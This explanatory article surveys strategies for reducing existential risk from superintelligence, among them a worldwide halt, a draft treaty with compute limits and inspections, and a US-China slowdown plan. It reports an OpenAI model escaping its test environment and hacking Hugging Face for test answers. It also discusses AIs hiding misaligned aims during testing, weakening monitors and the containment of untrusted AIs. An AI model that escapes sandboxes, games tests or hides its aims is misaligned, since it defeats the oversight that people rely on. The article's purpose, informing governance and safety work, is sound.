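# Strategies for reducing existential risk from superintelligence, and why choosing between them is hard

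## What is being decided, and what are the options?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most of these tasks, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that many experts expect them to succeed within a few years. If those experts are right, governments and companies must soon decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, how fast, and under whose control. The proposals range from an enforced worldwide stop to an all-out national race to build it, and no government can follow all of them at once.

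The proposals aim to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. A terrible war might not, if the survivors were free to rebuild.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Those aims need not be good, since a system that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned with the tyrant. Developers train a modern AI on examples and feedback rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and they have no reliable way to inspect the aims that result. This is hard to fix by trial and error, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explains in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). A capable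 system with the wrong aims might understand its situation and hide those aims until it no longer had a reason to, so the worst failures might not show up in testing.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs, has sketched how steep this could be in a scenario of an unrestrained race. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that AI software research in this scenario runs at 5 times today's pace in early 2030, 25 times by the middle of that year and 10,000 times by early 2031. These figures are illustrations of the feedback loop, and nobody has measured speedups like them.

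The loop also needs compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten trillion trillion operations. Nearly every strategy involves compute because it is the most physical ingredient of AI. A large stock of chips fills buildings and uses a conspicuous amount of electricity, while anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds.

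All of this assumes that superintelligence could come soon and would be enormously powerful, and many informed people reject one or both claims. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like Lee, do not. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lee's remark and disagrees with it, but grants that someone who expects no superintelligence for a long time should oppose a costly slowdown.

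### Where AI stands in December 2026

Current systems often work as agents, carrying out long tasks with many steps by using web browsers and other tools and by writing and running their own code. The evaluation group METR measures them by the length of the tasks they can reliably finish alone, counted in the time a person would need. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the newer rate, the length grows eightfold in a year instead of a little over threefold. The trend has since become harder to follow because the best models are now too capable for METR's tests to measure well.

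AI systems also do a growing share of AI development. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this work among their current uses. By the second quarter of 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. Writing code is only part of research, so another of Anthropic's experiments may be more informative. It compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, no AI yet designs its own successor without human help, though Anthropic warned that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

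Methods for controlling these systems lag well behind their capabilities. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved", and developers cannot guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. In 2026, an OpenAI model exploited previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test answers. Developers commonly use one AI to monitor another for this kind of behaviour, but AISI's tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

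### Who makes the choices now

A few companies mostly decide how AI is developed. *Summary*, published in April 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, says governments largely leave AI development and its key decisions to the laboratories. Washington has since become more involved, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 forum post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, says this led to an executive order, but calls the order's provisions fragile and says they don't cover biological weapons or loss of control. The post also counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI with human-level general ability.

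Governments have more power over AI than they have used, and most of it comes from their ability to control chips. Only a few firms design advanced AI chips, including NVIDIA in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that the United States and China could together direct all of these firms, because each is in one of the two countries or in a state that depends on them. He says too little about the rest of the world, since a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and much of the manufacturing is in Taiwan and South Korea. Still, no plan to slow AI worldwide could work if either the United States or China opposed it.

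### Four outcomes to avoid

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, judge strategies by how well they avoid four outcomes.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and they think it would probably end in extinction. Misuse means that people use AI to cause catastrophic harm, and the usual example is biological weapons. Great-power war could break out over AI if one state saw a rival about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Lock-in means that values, rulers or institutions become fixed in a way that later generations cannot undo.

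Kokotajlo's own list has five entries. He adds mass unemployment, arguing that governments have less reason to care about citizens whose labour they no longer need, and counts the concentration of power in a few companies as a separate danger. The outcomes within each list overlap. Mass unemployment could make a dictatorship easier to establish, and a war could push both sides into deploying AI they cannot control.

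To some extent, slowing AI development reduces these dangers together, because it gives researchers more time to work on alignment and rivals less reason to panic. But the methods used to slow AI down or keep it safe often increase a different danger. If a government gathers all advanced AI work into one guarded project, terrorists find it much harder to obtain a dangerous model, but foreign powers have reason to fear the project, and whoever runs it holds power that no one can check. Letting many companies develop and release AI freely spreads that power out, but it also makes the same models available to people who would misuse them.

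Barnett and Scher rate four strategies on the risks of loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in. They rate a national race low for misuse and high for the other three. Today's company-led approach is high for loss of control and misuse, and medium for war and lock-in. Mutual threats of sabotage are low for misuse, high for war and medium for the other two. A worldwide halt does best, with low ratings for everything except lock-in, which is medium because any body able to shut down AI projects everywhere could abuse that ability. MIRI adds that a halt one dominant state imposed after winning a race would carry a much higher risk of lock-in than a halt many states had built together.

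These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, and they assume each strategy is carried out roughly as described. They do not measure how likely governments are to adopt a strategy or stick with it, so the low risk ratings for a halt would not apply to one that collapsed after three years.

### How the list of options took shape

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience. Bostrom argued that society may be unable to prevent a dangerous technology forever, but can often influence which technologies come first. He therefore recommended slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that protect against it, an approach he called differential technological development. For AI, this implies that alignment methods should be ready before superintelligence is built. The principle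 is a clear enough guide to research funding, but it does not settle who should build superintelligence or what to do about a rival who will not wait.

Later writers filled that gap with strategies for particular actors. The closest to Bostrom's idea is "defensive acceleration", proposed by the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2023, which calls for heavy investment in technologies that favour defenders over attackers. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, described an American project to reach superintelligence first. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described states restraining one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

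Barnett and Scher brought these proposals together in May 2025, partly because they found earlier accounts vague. They describe four scenarios. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work, and then probably use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and to control AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" continues the present arrangement, and "Threat of Sabotage" follows Hendrycks's proposal. They expect the actual outcome to be a mix of the four, and they describe how the world could move from one scenario to another. For instance, states that monitored each other closely enough to make threats of sabotage credible would already have much of what an off switch requires.

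The AI Futures Project published a different list on 9 July 2026 in *AI 2040*. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had forecast a disastrous race. *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents this scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It recommends a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), in which companies in several countries advance slowly and in the open.

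That is Plan A, which the scenario compares with several alternatives. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme and uses the time it gains to work on safety. In Plan C, the leading laboratory gives up part of its lead for the same purpose, and a variant, C+, adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed. Plan S, for shutdown, stops frontier AI progress indefinitely. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how long it would take under each plan to get from AI that automates coding to AI capable of seizing power from humans. Hamamoto reports his medians as about six years for Plan A, two or three for Plan B, a year and a half for C+, and about one year for C and D. The authors recommend Plan A but don't dismiss a shutdown. In a discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project team called Plan S "a serious proposal" that might even be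 better.

Neither list covers everything. Barnett and Scher have no separate entry for rivals who raise AI capabilities slowly and together, and they leave the question of how to proceed safely until after a halt. The AI Futures Project has no plan that rests on mutual threats alone, although its Plan A includes a threat to destroy data centres if the deal fails. Its Plan B also differs from deterrence, because the sabotage is meant to win the race, not to keep both sides out of it. Together, the two lists give five main options.

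| Option | Speed | Who builds | What must be true for it to work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Work towards superintelligence stops, perhaps for decades | Nobody, though existing and specialised AI stays in use | The major powers agree, can detect cheating, and keep the agreement going until AI is safe to build | The agreement collapses into a new race, or its enforcers abuse their power |
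| Joint slowdown | Gradual, with pauses; several years from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Companies in several countries, under mutual inspection | The United States and China can check each other without trust, and alignment research succeeds while the deal lasts | The deal breaks down at a time when the world has far more compute |
| National race | As fast as the leader dares | One country's project, under government direction | The leader stays ahead, aligns its AI, and gains a decisive strategic advantage without starting a war | Loss of control, war, or unchecked power for the winner |
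| Sabotage deterrence | Slow, below the level that would provoke an attack | Rival states and their companies | Each state can see a rival's dangerous project and disable it in time | Sabotage escalates into war |
| Light-touch path | As fast as competition drives it; perhaps a year over the same stretch | Private companies | Companies solve alignment and prevent theft while competing, and defences keep up with attackers | Loss of control, and misuse of widely available models |

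The lettered plans fit these rows only loosely. Plan S is a halt, and Plan A is a joint slowdown. Plan B belongs with the national race, and Plans C and D belong with the light-touch path, though C+ involves more regulation than "light touch" suggests.

The letters are also easy to confuse because Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had already used them for a scale of how hard the world is trying to prevent an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will* summarises Greenblatt's Plan A as a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown, which is close to Plan A in *AI 2040*. It summarises Greenblatt's Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan D in *AI 2040* requires companies to spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and anything less counts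 as a worse "Plan E". A company with ten such people could easily fall short of that 1%, which would put it in Plan D on Greenblatt's scale but Plan E in *AI 2040*. An estimate of the danger under "Plan D" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale it uses.

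## Could the world agree to stop, and how would a halt work?

The best-known argument for a halt comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They conclude that if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die, including the builders. Their argument has three premises:

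1. Present methods do not let developers control what an AI ends up wanting.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone.
3. Humanity would get no second attempt.

The premise about control rests on the fact that developers cannot inspect the aims that training produces or edit them directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. In the same way, good behaviour in training is a poor guide to what an AI will pursue once it has more options.

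Many alignment researchers agree that this describes today's methods but expect better ones in time. OpenAI once had a team devoted to automating alignment research, and such automation is a key focus at Anthropic, in the hope that AI systems can help solve the problem before it becomes fatal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that early systems may be too weak to solve it quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on.

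Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might kill people without hating them, either to stop them from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing aims that don't include human survival. Sceptics such as Timothy B. Lee doubt that intelligence alone would give it that much power. Supporters of defensive acceleration hope to reduce the danger by building better defences. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, are much easier to launch than to stop, and that attackers may get new tools before defenders have finished fixing vulnerabilities.

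The premise about second attempts is that developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, but the test that matters comes when it is strong enough. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs after launch. Critics of this premise expect gradual progress, with each generation of AI exposing problems in time to fix them in the next. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 fits their view, because people noticed and could respond. It is also consistent with the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect people to survive the failures of weak systems. The two sides disagree about whether lessons from those failures will carry over to far stronger systems, and nobody has such a system to check.

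A person can doubt all three premises and still favour a halt. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. A 10% risk is much easier to argue for than near-certain death, but it supports a halt only if the halt would hold and would not create a comparable danger.

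### An off switch before a halt

Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown it is ready to stop AI on these grounds, so Barnett and Scher split their proposal in two. Countries would first build an "off switch", the capacity to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, for decades if necessary, and would decide separately whether to use it. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could still want an off switch, because the monitoring involved would also help against terrorists. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch doesn't mean shutting down all AI development (openparliament.ca).

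The design of a halt is far from finished. Barnett and Scher list as open questions what the simplest useful version would be, whether it could begin in the United States alone, and what legal powers a president would have to stop AI development tomorrow. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) addresses the technical side.

With an off switch in place, a halt might begin as an emergency response, for instance to an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium that could last much longer. Governments could also start with the pause, before any emergency. Either way, the timing would be difficult to choose, because a false alarm would be expensive and acting too late could be fatal, so governments would have to rely on forecasts of what the next systems could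 do.

Supporters of a halt disagree about whether to take the smaller step of building an off switch first. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, advises against it, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. An off switch is much easier to negotiate than an immediate halt, and almost as good if clear warnings come in time. Without such warnings, governments could have an off switch but never use it.

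### The draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty with fifteen articles. They start from the premise that no country can halt AI alone. They estimated that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but others continued, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

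The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the first, and possibly only, members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and in an emergency its head could change the limits for thirty days without the Council's approval. Other countries would have a reason to join, because the coalition would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Taiwan makes most of these chips but its status is disputed, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. The version on the book's website spreads power more widely. Its council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority vote.

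The agreement's main limits are on the size of training runs and the number of chips in one place. It measures chips against NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports the code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
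| Training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing AI | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Keeping or networking chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025 | Owner must keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

The limit on chips makes the upper limit on training slow to reach. Under realistic conditions, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the length of a training run in seconds is roughly its total FLOP divided by (10^15 × the number of chips). The largest cluster that can legally go unregistered, with 16 chips, would take about a week to reach the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

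Developers had already passed the upper limit when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would let people keep using existing models, partly because anyone can download many of them and no government could recall every copy. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from making those models much stronger.

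Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

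Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 chips could finish it in a week. Single discoveries can lower the requirement faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

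For this reason the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into training AI across scattered computers and into better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Each country would enforce the rules at home. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, few enough to make this conceivable.

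A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres to prevent superintelligence. They would have to state their purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The same threat would apply to countries that never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

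Most current uses of AI would stay legal. People could keep using today's chatbots, hobbyists could train small models, and companies could develop specialised AI for medicine or self-driving cars. Chip factories could keep working under supervision. The world would give up the benefits of more capable general-purpose systems while the halt lasted.

### How rivals could check on each other

A halt does not require the U.S. and Chinese governments to trust each other. Wagman (2026) argues in a September commentary, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that they could instead agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Under the draft, each government would use its own intelligence services to check the other, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both.

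Large data centres are the easiest to find. One H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Inspectors could visit other places with similar demand, such as aluminium smelters, to check that no one had converted them into data centres. Chipmakers' sales records would help locate smaller clusters, and the draft promises asylum to people who report hidden ones.

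New chips are fairly easy to track at present because few companies make the key parts. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could trace each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

It is harder to know what a registered chip is doing. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections, so that a data centre could run an existing chatbot but not train a new one. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

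Better chips might eventually replace some of the inspectors. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that work only with a valid operating licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable state cheating in secret. Until then, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access.

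A serious weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each veto a surprise inspection of itself. Such an inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists only of those two countries. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country would still have its satellites and spies, but it would have to decide whether to accuse or attack a nuclear power without having seen inside the suspected site. Majority voting, as in the version on the book's website, would remove this veto, though a great power might then refuse to sign.

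### Where the checks could fail

Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. By their figures, 1,000 chips could reach the 10^24 limit in about 12 days. The chips for a secret cluster may already be in China, since they estimate that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s. They also expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take two years, although the treaty text allows 120 days. A secret run just over the limit probably wouldn't produce anything close to superintelligence, because the limit includes a safety margin, though nobody knows how large that margin is.

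A violator could also split a training run across many small clusters. About 63 clusters of 16 chips have the same raw computing power as 1,000 chips in one place. Slow connections between the clusters would waste much of that power, which is why the draft bans research into better ways to train across distant sites. China is developing its own chip supply chain, and MIRI warns that controls on computing will become much less promising if chip production spreads before governments act.

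Existing AI may now be the biggest problem for a halt. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running the models that existed then would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that a halt would need stricter controls once AI could automate much of AI research. By mid-2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. If governments signed the agreement in December 2026, inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was using AI to answer customers or to invent cheaper training methods. Both involve running a finished model, so slow connections between chips would not separate them. Inspectors might have to examine what people were asking the AI to do, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

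### Surveillance and concentrated power

Even as written, the draft would give governments a great deal of control. They would know where nearly all powerful AI chips were, approve many training runs and keep track of scientists. The United States and China would make the rules, while other countries could only recommend changes.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this system, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence today, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict publication of nuclear research. They also argue that shared control and narrow legal powers would limit abuse.

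This reply is strongest for people who think superintelligence is both near and controllable. If it is far off, a halt would bring the surveillance without preventing any greater tyranny. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could control it, no dictator could use it to rule, and the reason to accept the surveillance would be to avoid extinction. Critics and supporters of the halt may therefore agree about the dangers of surveillance and still disagree about the treaty because they expect different things from AI.

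The amount of surveillance would also depend on whether the research ban worked. If training kept getting cheaper, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong, so they prefer to restrict a small group of specialists. But they admit that a few researchers pursuing an unconventional approach on common hardware could be very hard to detect. They think penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Such a law would need a very clear boundary between forbidden and permitted research, which the draft leaves the technical body to set and to revise as the field changes.

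### Is there any political will?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not ready to sign a halt agreement. MIRI replies that political will is often absent until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. MIRI proposes that governments start with pledges and hotlines, then share information and jointly test inspection methods, and only then agree on binding limits.

Some of the early steps have begun. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The next day, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the number above 1,200, including senior executives. The employees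 asked for the ability to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to use it, unlike the tens of thousands of people who had signed a public call for a ban on superintelligence in late 2025.

Anthropic has said it would not stop by itself because a pause by one company would change which company was ahead but accomplish much less than an agreement among several, with rules for starting and ending the pause, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that such an agreement would need both the United States and China.

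Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged the United States and China to slow AI development. Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that experts thought an agreement unlikely. The leaders instead agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is less ambitious than it sounds, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls the same talks an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two sides promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. On 11 November, Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted the American treasury secretary as saying that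 the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

A hotline is one of the early steps on MIRI's path, but countries would give up far less to set one up than to accept a halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and reports that companies and officials fear losing the lead to China. After the summit, analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected competition to continue despite the shared risk.

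MIRI is right that political will can appear quickly, but it may appear too late for this plan. More capable AI is likely to alarm governments, but it also makes everyday AI use harder to police, and every year of delay gives companies time to build more chips and find cheaper training methods. Work on inspections could start now, without any agreement to halt.

### When would it end, and who would gain by cheating?

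The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt could end when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and the world has strong controls on misuse. A single internationally monitored project might then go ahead. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they plan for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

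These conditions may be very hard to meet. Researchers would have to show that their methods work on a superintelligence without building one. They could experiment on existing models and on new ones below the limit, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that success with weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones. Anyone who fully accepts that argument may never find the evidence good enough. The Council would review the treaty every three years, but any change would need the consent of both the United States and China. If only one of them decided that it was safe to continue, that country would have to wait or withdraw from the treaty.

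A long halt would also raise the reward for cheating. In an open race, a project six months ahead can soon lose its lead, but when everyone else has stopped, even a slow secret project stays ahead as long as it remains hidden. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill the cheaters too. That argument should deter leaders who believe it, but it would not deter a government that thought its own scientists had solved alignment, and such a government would have the strongest reason to cheat.

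The treaty relies on the risk of being caught and attacked to deter those leaders. Keeping chips in known places helps, because other countries can watch them and disable them quickly. But those chips would give a country that openly broke the treaty a head start. Destroying the chips and chip factories could mean that country needed a decade or more to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the AI services it already uses, and because they thought inspections could control the risk.

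Scher and colleagues also describe ways to strengthen the draft treaty. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or move important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them. These measures would make open cheating harder but would do little about chips that inspectors had never found. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

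## Could the United States and China slow down together and still go ahead?

A halt leaves open how anyone could eventually build superintelligence safely. In a joint slowdown, rival powers would try to work that out while still developing AI. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a year-by-year story from a deal between the United States and China in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040.

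The plan is a recommendation, but its consequences are meant as predictions of what would happen if governments tried it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten that American leaders make only good decisions in the story. Other countries pursue their own interests and try to thwart the United States when that serves them.

Plan A takes the form of a scenario because its writers think it is hard to write a plausible story in which most AI proposals succeed. Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, objects that a scenario can easily favour its writers' preferred outcome, and that the detail makes it look more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that writing the story repeatedly forced the writers to drop ideas that contradicted one another. A consistent story is some evidence that a plan's parts are compatible, but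 very weak evidence that governments would carry it out.

### How the deal would work

The deal starts with a chip search much like the one a halt would need. The authors estimate that it would find 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would move the known chips into licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country could install and check monitoring equipment. Alexander expects this equipment to take a year or two to develop.

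Nobody would need to track phones or home computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. It reports that the largest training run so far on machines in different places reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used specialised AI chips.

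Development would pause until both governments were confident that nobody could steal the models. In the story the pause lasts until January 2030, though Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that it could last longer if they were not yet confident. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would then go on training and selling AI under a shared ceiling on its capabilities. The United States and China would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. Other countries would have little say, but would receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

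The plan would get most of its progress from adding chips, and it tries to hold back improvements in algorithms. A large model that reasons in readable English is easier to supervise than a smaller, more efficient one that reasons in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read. Better algorithms could also leak to a secret project, which would have few chips but could easily copy an idea.

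Companies would have to publish their research as they went. In the preferred version of the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, outsiders could see almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs, and companies would keep only the trained models secret. Ajeya Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the countries would decide what to regulate, because scientists anywhere could notice a dangerous line of research and raise the alarm. Openness would also give companies less reason to look for better algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once, but this probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress enough. According to a participant in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, has said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

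### The long stay at human level

In the mid-2030s the two governments would stop raising the limit on AI capabilities, at about the level of the best human experts. They would hold it there until around 2040 while billions of these AIs worked on alignment and much else. Ordinary life would still change quickly. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in this scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

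The AIs asked to solve alignment may themselves be misaligned, so the plan aims to get useful work from them before anyone trusts them. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards who search everyone for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Researchers would also create deliberately misaligned AIs, strictly contained, to learn what they could do. If an AI escaped anyway, people would be ready to bargain with it.

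None of these measures would contain a superintelligence, so governments would have to halt AI progress at the right level of capability. That level could be hard to judge, because a model might be ordinary at biology and extraordinary at hacking. Much of the monitoring also depends on readable reasoning, which is already becoming less reliable in today's models, but the authors expect companies to keep reasoning readable once they no longer have to race. One of them added in the launch discussion that the pause should come at a lower level if containment failed at the level of top experts, and should last longer if alignment took longer. Nobody would build superintelligence until alignment had succeeded and governments had then handed some final decisions to AI.

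### Why not wait longer?

More time for alignment research seems safer, but Plan A allows only about a decade, mainly because it expects the deal to fall apart eventually. Alexander points to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A needs about eleven years between the deal and superintelligence, which is much longer than the Iran deal lasted but well short of the arms treaties' few decades.

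The hidden chips also limit how long the deal could safely last. In a branch of the story about a secret Chinese project, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and half of them are doing AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project has. According to the story's calculations, such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. An unexpected discovery could shorten this. One reply to Zvi Mowshowitz's post argues that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less computing have been rare, and that Plan A would not obviously make them more common. That is a reasonable guide to the average case, but a single such breakthrough would be enough to speed up the secret project.

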